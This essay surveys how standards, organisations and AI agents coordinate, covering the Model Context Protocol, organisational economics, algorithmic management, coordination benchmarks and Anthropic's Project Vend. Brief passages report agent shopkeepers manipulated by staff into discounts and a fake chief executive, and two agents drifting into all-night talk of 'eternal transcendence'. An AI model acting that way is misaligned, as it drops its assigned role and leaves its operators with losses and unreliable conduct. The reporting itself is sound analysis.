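Firms can keep their own designs without agreeing on a standard in advance if they use a converter, as a traveller does with a plug adapter. Language models could make converters much cheaper to build, since they can read the documentation for two designs and write code that translates between them.

Cheap converters raise $B$, the payoff when each firm sticks to its own design. If $B$ rises from 1 to 1.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, each firm insists on its own design six times in seven instead of three times in four. The firms choose the same design less often, in 24 per cent of cases instead of 37.5, but each firm's average payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.7. Better translation may therefore lead to more formats and still make people better off.

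A company can block a converter, as Nintendo did when Atari built one to let Atari's customers play Nintendo's games. Converters can also fail, and Farrell and Simcoe report that device drivers, which translate between an operating system and hardware such as printers, are widely believed to be the most common cause of system failures. For a connection that people use billions of times a day, a shared standard is usually faster and more reliable than a converter.

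### Standards for AI agents

Developers of AI agents have recently had to solve this problem themselves. An agent that books travel or edits files has to connect to other software. Connecting 10 AI applications to 1,000 tools separately would take 10,000 pieces of code, one for each pair. A shared format reduces that to 1,010, one for each application and each tool.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published such a format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. OpenAI and Google announced the following spring that they would support it. Farrell and Saloner call this pattern, in which one firm moves and the rest follow, market leadership. Each company probably had less to gain from having its own format win than from using the same format as the others, since the specification was free to use and the companies compete mainly on their models.

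The Model Context Protocol was already widely used when Anthropic gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025. By then developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 97 million times a month, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The foundation's eight top-tier members include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation). Its board controls the budget and admits new projects, but the protocol's maintainers kept control of technical decisions.

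Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a change to the protocol goes through these steps:

1. The author persuades a working group to sponsor the proposal. After 180 days without a sponsor, the proposal lapses, though the author can revive it.
2. The author builds a prototype that others can run. A design document without code isn't enough.
3. The Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks, accept the proposal, reject it or send it back.
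4. If the change affects how software behaves, someone writes tests that cover each "must" and "should" in the text, with a recorded reason for any left out.
5. The sponsor checks that everything is complete and marks the proposal final.

Several of these rules address familiar problems. Requiring a prototype puts "running code" before consensus. Contributors license their work under fixed public terms, so nobody has to negotiate royalties with them, though this can't bind a patent owner who never contributes. The project's two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision, which prevents endless deadlock. Both work at Anthropic, where Soria Parra helped invent the protocol, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Seats belong to individuals, not companies, but the Lead Maintainers are still not the neutral referee of Farrell and Simcoe's model.

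The Model Context Protocol (MCP) governance page names two Lead Maintainers and six other Core Maintainers, all of them people. Agents can do some of the surrounding work. *Contributing to MCP* requires contributors to disclose any help from AI, and separate rules limit when an agent may report a problem or submit a change. A maintainer may also ask a model for advice before voting, but the published rules don't show how often that happens.

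Google took a similar route with Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different companies describe their abilities and pass tasks to one another. It announced the protocol with more than 50 partner companies in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. IBM merged its competing design into Agent2Agent later that year.

Official bodies have moved more slowly. The World Wide Web Consortium has hosted a discussion group on agent protocols since 2025, and participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force have submitted drafts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. The protocols that developers already use will probably shape what these bodies can agree on, because few people want to replace software that works.

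### What agreement requires

Participants can settle on an arbitrary convention by remembering a few past encounters. If they prefer different outcomes, more intelligence may make them better at holding out for the one they want. It could also make them better at committing to a design before their rivals do, but if two firms both acquire that skill, they may launch incompatible products at the same time.

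Narrow software can do much of the work, such as running conformance tests, publishing drafts and even tossing a coin to break a deadlock. Judging whether a group has reached rough consensus takes more understanding, and a general-purpose model could plausibly help. The companies would still have to trust the model not to favour its own developer, which is a concern when the standard governs AI products and several committee members sell AI.

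Designers decide what a standard should cover, who may object and when to abandon an old convention. Engineers at one company decided what MCP should cover before there was any committee, and anyone can now propose an alternative through the process that governs changes. Replacing the protocol altogether would be harder, even if a model designed a better one, because each of the thousands of developers who use MCP would want to know whether the others were going to switch.

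## Coordination inside organisations

Switching to a new protocol is easier inside one company, because a manager can tell everyone to switch on the same day. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why so much coordination relies on managers' instructions when markets exist. A worker usually moves between departments because someone told him to, not because a price changed.

Coase answered that using a market is itself costly, because someone has to find out the prices, negotiate, and agree a contract for each deal. A restaurant that hired its cook separately for every dish would have to negotiate with him each time. Employment replaces these contracts with one, in which the worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. Herbert Simon modelled this formally in 1951. The employer gains by choosing the task later, when she knows more about what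 is needed, such as whether the freezer has broken. The worker accepts because he doesn't much mind which of the permitted tasks she picks.

Coase thought that a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying the same thing outside. He noticed that most inventions lower both costs, so they can make firms larger or smaller. AI could have either effect, since it could make it cheaper to negotiate with outsiders or to supervise work inside a large firm. Hadfield and Koh argue that the obstacles to a firm's unlimited growth, such as slow communication and a dislike of work, seem to apply to people but not to AI agents.

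### Rules, plans and conversation

Simon also stressed how little anyone can attend to at once. A team of 10 people has 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a department of 100 has 4,950. In the 1970s Jay Galbraith built a theory of organisations on this limit. He argued that the less people know about a task beforehand, the more information they have to exchange while doing it.

Organisations start by writing rules for predictable cases and sending exceptions to a manager. When too many exceptions reach her, she can set targets and let her staff decide how to meet them. If she is still overloaded, the organisation has two options, according to Galbraith. It can reduce the need to communicate, by keeping spare stock or giving one team everything it needs for a job, or it can increase its capacity to communicate, through better information systems or direct contact between departments. Southwest's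 crew schedulers had too little slack and too little capacity when the 2022 storm arrived.

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), James Thompson distinguished three kinds of dependence between parts of an organisation and matched each with a means of coordination.

| Dependence | Example | Means of coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Two bank branches share a budget and a reputation but rarely deal with each other | Standard rules |
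| Sequential | One plant makes parts that another assembles | Plans and schedules |
| Reciprocal | An airline's flight operations need serviceable aircraft from maintenance, and maintenance gets its work from flight operations | Mutual adjustment, in which people exchange news as they go |

Mutual adjustment takes the most effort, so Thompson expected organisations to put reciprocally dependent people in the same unit and to use plans or rules to coordinate everyone else. Software already applies rules and computes schedules. Mutual adjustment is harder to automate because what a mechanic finds may change the flight plan, which may change what the mechanic should repair next.

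### Passing hard problems upward

Luis Garicano's 2000 model explains why one manager can serve many workers. Workers learn to solve common problems, and they pass unusual ones to somebody who knows more. The organisation has to decide how much each worker should learn.

Suppose each worker at a support centre receives 100 problems a month, of five types that come up 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3 times. Keeping a worker trained for one type costs $200 a month. A manager who earns $40 an hour can solve every type, and each question takes her 30 minutes, or $20. Training a worker is worthwhile for the type that comes up 15 times, because it saves $300 of the manager's time, but not for the type that comes up seven times, where it saves only $140.

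| | Types each worker learns | Questions passed up per worker | Workers per manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Training costs $100 instead of $200 | 4 | 3 | 100 |
| A question takes 15 minutes instead of 30 | 2 | 25 | 24 |

Workers decide more for themselves when knowledge is easier to acquire, and less when communication is easier, because they can then ask a manager instead of learning the answer. Easier communication can raise or lower the number of workers per manager, since the manager answers each question faster but receives more of them.

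Nicholas Bloom, Garicano and colleagues found this pattern in 2014 in data on manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. Plant managers and production workers tended to have more autonomy where software gave them better information, and less where firms had internal data networks. Firms were not randomly assigned the technology, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

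An AI assistant that explains a fault to a worker makes knowledge easier to acquire, while a program that summarises the worker's problem for her manager makes communication easier. Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs have extended the theory to programs that work on their own. In their model, basic programs take over routine problems and people move towards exceptions. More advanced programs handle the exceptions, and people move back to routine work. So whether people keep the exceptions depends on how capable the programs are.

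### When no rule covers the case

The problems Garicano describes have right answers that somebody knows. Managers also face cases that nobody foresaw, where the employment contract gives no guidance and staff have to trust one another. Economists call the informal understandings that govern such cases relational contracts. No court can enforce them, so people honour them only while the future relationship is worth more than the gain from breaking them.

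Robert Gibbons and Rebecca Henderson argued in 2012 that a relational contract has to be both credible and clear. At Toyota, for example, an assembly worker who notices a fault can pull a cord that may stop the production line. She has to believe that her manager won't punish her for the lost output, and she has to know what counts as a good reason, which no list of faults can fully specify. Workers learn this from cases, such as seeing a manager thank a colleague who stopped the line for a loose bolt. Rivals can't copy this understanding as quickly as they could install a cord.

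Part of a manager's job is to decide unforeseen cases in a way that teaches everyone what to expect next time. Hadfield and Koh ask how developers could build AI agents that similarly use shared norms to handle cases their instructions don't cover. Incentives are another difficulty, because a promise of future reward has little effect on an agent trained only to maximise the number of customers served.

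### A merger in the laboratory

Shared understandings help the people who have them but can get in the way when outsiders join. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer had groups of students develop such understandings in a laboratory and then merged the groups. Each "firm" was two students who had the same 16 pictures of offices. In each round, the experimenters showed the "manager" eight of the pictures in a particular order, and the manager described them so that the "employee" could pick them out. Each earned $1 minus a third of a cent for every second they took. The two swapped roles every round.

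The pairs invented a shorthand, which cut their average time from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth. One pair began with a long description of a picture of three people looking at charts on two computers, and ended up saying just "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". Another pair named a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like a professor of that name.

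Weber and Camerer then merged pairs of firms. For ten more rounds, one manager described pictures to her old partner and to somebody from the other firm at the same time. The average time jumped to 130 seconds, and all 11 merged groups were slower at first than the firms they came from. The newcomer took 146 seconds and the old partner took 114, because he had to wait while the manager explained pictures he already knew. Times then fell, averaging 61 seconds over the last five rounds, compared with 52 in the last five before the merger. In five control sessions, groups of three that had worked together from the start were as fast as pairs, so group size doesn't explain the slowdown.

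Participants expected the merged firms to average 69 seconds, but the firms averaged 86. Participants blamed the slowdown on the people from the other firm instead of on the differences between the two firms' languages. A merged firm needed three people instead of four, and with the saved wage included, it overtook the original firms in the sixth round. A merger like this could therefore still pay if the firm lasted long enough.

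The task leaves out nearly everything else in a company's culture, including disputes over pay and status. Even so, the newcomer lacked information, not intelligence, because nobody can work out who Uday Rao is from the name alone. A program with a record of the pair's conversations could have translated for the newcomer.

### Software that gives the orders

In 2015 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues used the term "algorithmic management" for software that assigns, monitors and evaluates people's work. They interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers, who accepted most automated assignments but found ways around them. Some went offline in areas where they didn't want passengers.

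Amazon's warehouse software tracked each worker's pace and automatically generated warnings and dismissals, according to documents that The Verge published in 2019. At one warehouse in Baltimore, Amazon dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in roughly a year. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system.

A field experiment at Alibaba tested whether people work differently when a machine gives the instructions. For 15 days, Bing Bai and colleagues had half the workers in a warehouse get their lists of items to collect from a machine and the other half from a person. The same rule determined who got which list in both groups. Workers who dealt with the machine thought the process was fairer and picked items 16 to 18 per cent faster, perhaps because they didn't suspect it of favouritism. People may therefore prefer a machine for routine orders like these, but the experiment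 didn't test more serious decisions, such as who keeps their job.

### When managers overrule the program

Managers may have information that a program lacks, but the evidence is mixed on whether letting them overrule it helps. In a field experiment by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha at a car parts retailer, merchants could override software that recommended what to stock. The overrides reduced profit by 5.77 per cent overall. They raised profit for products whose sales were still growing, where past data are less useful for predicting the future, and lowered it for mature and declining products.

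Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied a hiring test at 15 firms with low-skilled service jobs. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15 per cent longer. Managers who more often overruled its recommendations hired people who left sooner. This comparison wasn't an experiment, but if those managers had been using good private information about applicants, their hires should have stayed longer.

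Robert Fildes and colleagues examined over 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies. When staff made large adjustments to a forecast, its accuracy tended to improve, probably because they had a definite reason for the change, such as a coming promotion. Small adjustments often made the forecasts worse.

A designer can also learn from overrides. Packers at Alibaba ignored the software's choice of box for 5.8 per cent of parcels, sometimes because they had found a better solution and sometimes because the recommended packing was too fiddly. Jiankun Sun and colleagues trained a program to predict when packers would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those parcels in advance. In a randomised trial, switching fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent of the targeted parcels, and packing them took 4.5 per cent less time.

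Someone who can overrule a program makes the final decision. Hadfield and Koh describe Zhong's model of who should decide last when each decision is either right or wrong. In this model, it should be the decision-maker with the higher ratio of the chance of correcting an existing error to the chance of introducing a new one.

Suppose 20 per cent of first drafts are wrong, and a person and a program review every draft, one after the other. The person corrects 80 per cent of the errors she receives but spoils 8 per cent of the correct drafts, a ratio of 10. The program corrects only 60 per cent but spoils 2 per cent, a ratio of 30. If the person reviews last, 9.2 per cent of the final decisions are wrong. If the program reviews last, only 6.0 per cent are, although the person is better at finding errors. The merchants may have had the same weakness with mature products, where the software was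 usually right and they therefore had many correct choices to spoil.

The ratios can differ from case to case, so neither the AI nor people need to make the final decision every time. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment in which the best simple arrangement came close to this. The AI decided alone when it was confident enough and left the other cases to people.

### A program on the team

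Working beside a program raises different problems from checking its decisions. *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) studied teams playing a Nintendo game in which players collect ingredients for a recipe. There were 110 two-person teams, each playing 12 rounds, and a program replaced one member of some teams after the sixth (*When AI Teammates Come On Board, Performance Drops*, Harvard Business Review, 2024). Over the remaining rounds, those teams gathered three fewer ingredients on average than teams that stayed together.

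The program played the game better than people did, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the loss. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found more coordination failures in the teams with a program. The loss was greatest in the short term and among low- and medium-skilled teams. Part of the loss may have come from losing a familiar partner, since a human newcomer also slowed the groups in the merger experiment. Comparing these teams with teams that stayed together can't separate the effect of losing a partner from the effect of adding a program.

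A trial with language models at Procter & Gamble had more encouraging results. The researchers randomly assigned 776 professionals to work with or without AI, according to One Useful Thing's *The Cybernetic Teammate*, written by a co-author of the study. The paper of the same name, by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, found that people using AI produced balanced solutions whatever their professional background, and reported more positive emotions. Unlike a player in the Nintendo game, who has to anticipate a partner moving at the same moment, an employee developing a product idea can read a language model's suggestion, reject it and ask again, so the employee does the adjusting.

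### Twice as much code to check

When AI speeds up one part of a process, the next part may not keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A merged pull request is a proposed code change that the company has accepted, normally after a colleague has reviewed it.

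The company reached its target in April 2026, when pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3. AI was responsible for only part of the increase, since other things changed over the same months. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they began using AI with coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and some alternative methods gave smaller effects.

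The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, because there were also more developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
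| With an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved twice as many as before without comment. Changes written by AI took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to acceptance, after allowing for author, month and size.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But we couldn't tell from this measure whether the code will become harder to maintain over several years. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code, and silent approvals spread very little of it. If team members stop reading one another's work, they may lose the shared shorthand that made Weber and Camerer's pairs fast.

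Open-source software shows a similar tendency, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in projects at 224 organisations reviewed AI-written pull requests less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests made with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code went through faster than changes that core members wrote themselves.

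### An AI agent as the boss

Some developers have used AI agents as managers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claudius, an agent using Claude models from 2025, ran a small shop in the company's offices. The shop lost money in the first trial, partly because staff talked Claudius into discounts. For the second trial, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius better tools and put it under a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial requests.

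The shop mostly stopped losing money, but the CEO may not be the reason. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and the CEO approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic points out that both ran on the same AI model and so shared many weaknesses. In Garicano's model, passing a problem upward helps because the manager knows something the worker doesn't, but a manager that runs on the same AI model as the worker may have no extra knowledge.

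Two other changes helped more. Anthropic required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and gave the sale of custom clothing to a separate agent with its own tools. People still had to handle the exceptions. Both agents were ready to fix a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Staff also persuaded Claudius that one of them had been elected chief executive, and the project's supervisors had to restore Seymour Cash to the post.

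Andon Labs later opened a real shop in San Francisco, in April 2026. It put an agent called Luna, which also runs on Claude, in charge of the business and its two employees, and gave it $100,000, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed candidates and hired the employees. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported soon after the opening that Luna had also made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders.

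In August, Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that the agent had lost track of the lateness policy it had written, and somebody had to remind it. Andon Labs said a human manager would probably have acted sooner. The shop was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

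These demonstrations had no control group, and Andon Labs benefits from the publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing. Many new shops with human managers also lose money, so specific failures, such as forgetting a policy, are more informative. A calendar reminder or a better memory system might fix that kind of failure without making the model more intelligent.

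### Authority and blame

People at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's decision to dismiss the worker and carried it out, according to Pandey's (2026) *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. The company, not Luna, is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). Other workers described having an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*.

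That reaction may depend on the kind of decision. In a 2018 online experiment, Lee asked 228 people to judge imagined management decisions made by either a person or an algorithm. They considered the two about equally fair at assigning tasks and scheduling shifts. For hiring and evaluating people, they trusted the algorithm less, even though it made the same decision. Although the situations were imagined, the result fits the Alibaba workers, who were happy to take picking lists from a machine.

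The law has so far mostly kept people responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on wrong advice from its chatbot, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A European Union directive that member states must apply by December 2026 requires a human to decide whether to suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. A human signature alone may not be enough, since in 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in some of Uber's dismissals of drivers was little more than symbolic.

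Blame also gives managers a reason to be careful. A human manager who dismisses the wrong person can lose her job or her reputation, and the worker has somebody to appeal to. A program has no savings or career to lose. Hadfield and Koh discuss making a registered person or company liable for everything an agent does, which fits badly with the usual principle that people answer only for what they could foresee or control. The alternative is to let agents own assets that a court could seize, as it can from a corporation. Either arrangement could give an AI manager's decisions legal backing without making the manager more capable, and a more capable manager would still need one of them to have that backing.

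### Where organisations need intelligence

Participants who only follow rules or schedules can have quite limited abilities, like the warehouse robots. Those who depend on each other need to understand what a partner is doing and adjust to it. The Nintendo program's skill at the game was not enough for that. Language models can at least discuss a plan, which should make them better partners, provided they have access to what the rest of the team knows.

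Narrow tools can do much of the work of managing. Anthropic's checklist improved the shop more than putting a second language model in charge of the first did. Judging unforeseen cases takes broader ability, and a general-purpose model can already handle some of them. But replacing a narrow program with such a model can also create more exceptions than people have time to check, as the software company found when its developers began producing twice as many changes.

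The designer has to decide which cases a program may settle alone. He et al. recommend choosing in advance which code changes can skip human review, and setting targets for the depth of review as well as for output. These choices depend on error rates, which a company can measure, and on who will answer for mistakes, which its owners, staff and the courts have to decide.

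## Coordination without an agreed protocol

Someone in a company can write a rule to keep two teams out of each other's way. Programs that share files, machines or data need similar rules, and without them a group of programs can halt completely.

Suppose five agents sit in a ring with one tool between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the tools on both sides to do a job. If all five pick up the tool on their left at once, each waits for ever for its neighbour to put one down. This is a deadlock, which also occurs when warehouse robots block one another in a ring. Edsger Dijkstra posed the puzzle in 1965, and the usual version has five philosophers sharing forks.

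The designer can prevent this deadlock by numbering the tools from 1 to 5 and having every agent pick up the lower-numbered of its two tools first. The agent between tools 5 and 1 then starts with tool 1, on the opposite side from the others. This works because the agent holding the highest-numbered tool in use can always finish its job and put both tools down. Any tool it still needs has a higher number, so that tool is free. The agents don't have to understand the rule, but the designer has to know all the tools in advance. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the agents get an equal number of turns.

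Intelligence alone can't replace such a rule. If five agents reason in the same way and act at the same time, they always do the same thing. They can't all work at once, so none ever works. Daniel Lehmann and Michael Rabin proved in 1981 that no fixed procedure can solve the problem if every agent follows the same one and there is no central coordinator. They also showed that tossing coins can solve it. If each agent chooses its first tool by a coin toss, the chance that all five reach in the same direction is 1 in 16.

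### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) put language models in this position. On each step, an agent could take the tool on its left or the one on its right, put its tools down, or wait. A run lasted up to 30 steps. The agents either all acted at once or took turns, and in the basic version they couldn't talk.

| Agents | Deadlock, acting at once | Deadlock, taking turns | Jobs per step, acting at once |
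|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 13% | 0% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.15 |

When agents acted simultaneously, random agents had the fewest deadlocks, but three of the language models got more done. Each figure comes from 20 or 30 runs, so GPT-5.2's true deadlock rate could be from about 11 to 47 per cent. The benchmark counts a deadlock as soon as agents hold every tool and nobody can work, even though they could put a tool down on the next step. It therefore measures how well agents avoid deadlocks, not whether they could get out of them. When taking turns, Claude's agents failed by running out of time rather than deadlocking. They spent about 36 per cent of their actions waiting, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini.

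Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks, and changed its situation.

| Change | Deadlock, acting at once |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| No stated goal | 100% |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% |
| One round of messages before acting | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Instruction to predict the neighbours' choices | 5% |
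| Instruction to wait sometimes before taking a tool | 0% |
| Odd–even rule | 0% |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

With one round of messages, all the agents announce their plans at once and cannot revise them. With three rounds, they can react to each other, but this takes four to five times as many calls to the model. The agents did what they had announced 76 per cent of the time.

Under the odd–even rule, even-numbered agents start with the tool on their right and odd-numbered ones with the tool on their left. Some neighbours therefore reach for the same tool first, and the one that misses it waits empty-handed, so the agents can't all get stuck holding one tool and waiting for another. Five agents finished the most jobs under this rule, 0.73 per step, but it divided the jobs unevenly. With random waiting, they finished only 0.28 jobs per step. The instruction to predict the neighbours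 also advised waiting if everyone seemed likely to reach at once, so it didn't test reasoning about others alone.

The larger group had fewer deadlocks. A deadlock in this ring needs every agent to hold exactly one tool, so a single agent that behaves differently can prevent it. If each of ten agents chose a direction by coin toss, they would all reach the same way only once in 512 times. Larger groups won't have this advantage if two or three agents can block one another by themselves, as they often can when they share files.

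Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that whether a model coordinates depends on the protocol, not the model's capability. A protocol is a fixed set of rules for who may send what message or act when. Their results show that it can make a very large difference to one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they tested the new instructions and the longer discussions only on that model. Under identical rules, the five models' results still ranged from 25 to 90 per cent.

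### Ruling out deadlock in advance

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) guarantees that agents never get stuck waiting for one another's messages, whatever the language models write. Testing can miss such a deadlock if it happens only once in ten thousand runs.

A developer describes the whole group's work in one program, and a compiler turns it into a separate program for each participant. In one example, a planner writes a plan and decides whether a person should review it. If so, the planner sends the plan to a reviewer, who sends comments to an organiser. Either way, an executor carries out the plan and sends the result to the organiser, who writes a summary.

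The organiser doesn't know what the planner decided, so if the executor's result arrives first, the organiser can't tell whether comments are still coming. It may miss them if it goes ahead, or wait forever if it doesn't. The language therefore requires every decision to have an owner, in this case the planner, and the compiler adds a message from the owner to the other participants that need to know its choice. Each participant then knows which messages to expect and in what order.

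The proof, which Bollig and colleagues also checked in Lean, a proof assistant, treats each model as a black box, so it holds regardless of how good the answers are. It guarantees the order of messages but not the quality of the plan. It also requires each step to produce an answer of the expected type, such as a yes or no where the program needs one.

A language model can write the overall description while the system is running. It only has to produce one valid description, which the compiler turns into separate programs. It would be unreasonable to expect the model to write five such programs itself and have their messages always match. This divides the designer's work between a general-purpose model, which decides who should do what, and a narrow program, the compiler, which ensures that the parts fit together.

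### When nobody has agreed a rule

All of these remedies work only if someone foresaw the conflict. Without a rule, agents that see different things have to choose actions that fit together, which can be hard even when they want the same outcome.

Suppose two repair robots share a power supply that can run only one of them at a time. Each robot's machine is broken half the time, independently of the other, and each robot sees only its own machine. A repair is worth 1, but if both robots start work, the fuse blows and neither machine gets fixed. If the robots could talk, they would make a repair whenever at least one machine was broken, for an average of 0.75. If they can't, the best possible average is 0.5. They can get this by having the same robot always stay idle, or by having each robot work whenever its own machine is broken, which succeeds only if the other machine is fine.

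A program could find the best pair of plans by trying them all. Each robot might see either of two things and has to choose whether to work or wait in each case, so it has four possible plans, and there are 16 pairs. If the robots make several decisions in a row, a plan has to cover every sequence of things a robot might have seen. With four decisions, each robot has about a billion plans, and there are about a billion billion pairs.

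A robot acting alone can simplify its decision by estimating the state of the world from what it has seen and picking the best action given that estimate. With two robots, A and B, A's best action also depends on what B will do, which depends on what B has seen, and A doesn't know what B has seen. Changing B's plan for one situation can therefore change what A should do in many others.

Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that finding the best joint plan is complete for a class called NEXP, even with only two agents. This means that every problem in NEXP can be translated into this one, including some that provably have no fast method. No program, however intelligent, can therefore find the best plan quickly in every case. This result doesn't depend on an unproven assumption, whereas scheduling and finding equilibrium prices are hard only if a widely believed conjecture is true.

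As with the other results of this kind, particular cases may be easy, and agents may need only a reasonably good plan. The difficulty also comes from agents not sharing what they observe. If they can share all their observations instantly and without penalty, they can plan like a single agent that sees everything they see.

### Codes that strangers can't read

Engineers usually train programs together until they learn a good joint plan, rather than computing the best one. Programs trained this way may be unable to work with partners they didn't train with.

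Researchers have studied coordination without an agreed protocol using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players help each other with a limited supply of hints about a card's colour or number. Programs that practise with copies of themselves learn to give these hints extra meanings. One pair might learn that a hint about red means "discard your oldest card", while another uses blue for this. These codes work well within each pair, but an outsider has no way to guess them.

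In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues found that a program that scored about 24 out of 25 with its usual partner scored less than 3 with partners that had learned by the same method in separate training runs. They explained the cause with a small game. Two players who can't talk each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

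Suppose two programs each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Programs that practise together can settle on any of the nine and score 1 every time. But if two programs that haven't practised together have each settled on one of the nine, they match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would do much better to choose the 0.9 lever, which stands out because it is the only one with that value. It is a focal point, like those Thomas Schelling found people use to coordinate.

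Other-play, a method from Hu and colleagues, trains a program to find this lever by itself. During practice, it shuffles the labels of the nine equivalent levers separately for each partner, so that one program's third lever may be the other's seventh. Agreeing on "the third lever" no longer helps, so the programs learn to pull the lever worth 0.9. In Hanabi, shuffling the colours raised the average score to about 15 with partners the programs had not trained with. However, the designer has to know which labels are interchangeable.

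Those results are now out of date, because language models have learned from much of the same text. "Red" already means red to all of them, and they can explain a plan in words. Saaket Agashe and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models coped better with unfamiliar partners than programs that had been trained together. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, the same study found that the models did well when the relevant facts were clear to everyone and struggled when they had to infer what a partner believed.

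### What a pair loses by splitting a puzzle

A shared language still leaves a cost. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured it with 32 kinds of puzzle. In a maze, for instance, each of two agents saw about half of the cells, and they had to exchange messages to find a route. The puzzles were mostly easy for one agent that saw everything. If $s_{\text{alone}}$ is the average score of one copy of a model with all the information, and $s_{\text{pair}}$ is the average score of two copies with half each, then

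$$\text{collaboration tax} = s_{\text{alone}} - s_{\text{pair}}.$$

The experiment covered 11 models, with 50 runs of each puzzle. A third arrangement gave one agent both halves, still separate, to measure how much of the loss came from combining them. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Puzzles | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both halves | Two agents, one half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes and maps | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
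| Networks and family trees | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Timetables, seating and other constraints | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

One agent could combine the halves with little trouble, so 80 to 86 per cent of the loss came from having two agents instead of one. The loss was largest for routes, because one misunderstanding about a wall or a direction makes every later step wrong.

The strongest models lost the least. GPT-5's average score fell from 0.99 when working alone to 0.93 when working with a copy of itself, while the weakest models lost about half of their success. On the constraint puzzles, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than one, as did two copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

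Sun and colleagues sorted the failures into four stages of a conversation:

| Stage | What the agents should do | What went wrong in one case |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Only state facts that one of them can see | An agent mixed up rows and columns and reported walls that weren't there |
| Querying | Ask for missing facts | Two agents took turns announcing clues and never asked a question |
| Integration | Write down the combined facts before answering | A pair agreed on the first step through a maze and then stopped |
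| Re-derivation | Have the partner work through the answer again | An agent proposed a route through a cell its own map showed as a wall, and ended the conversation before its partner could check |

Two-thirds of the failed runs had problems at more than one stage. A language model sorted the problems by stage, and human experts agreed with it fairly well on the first three stages and less well on the last.

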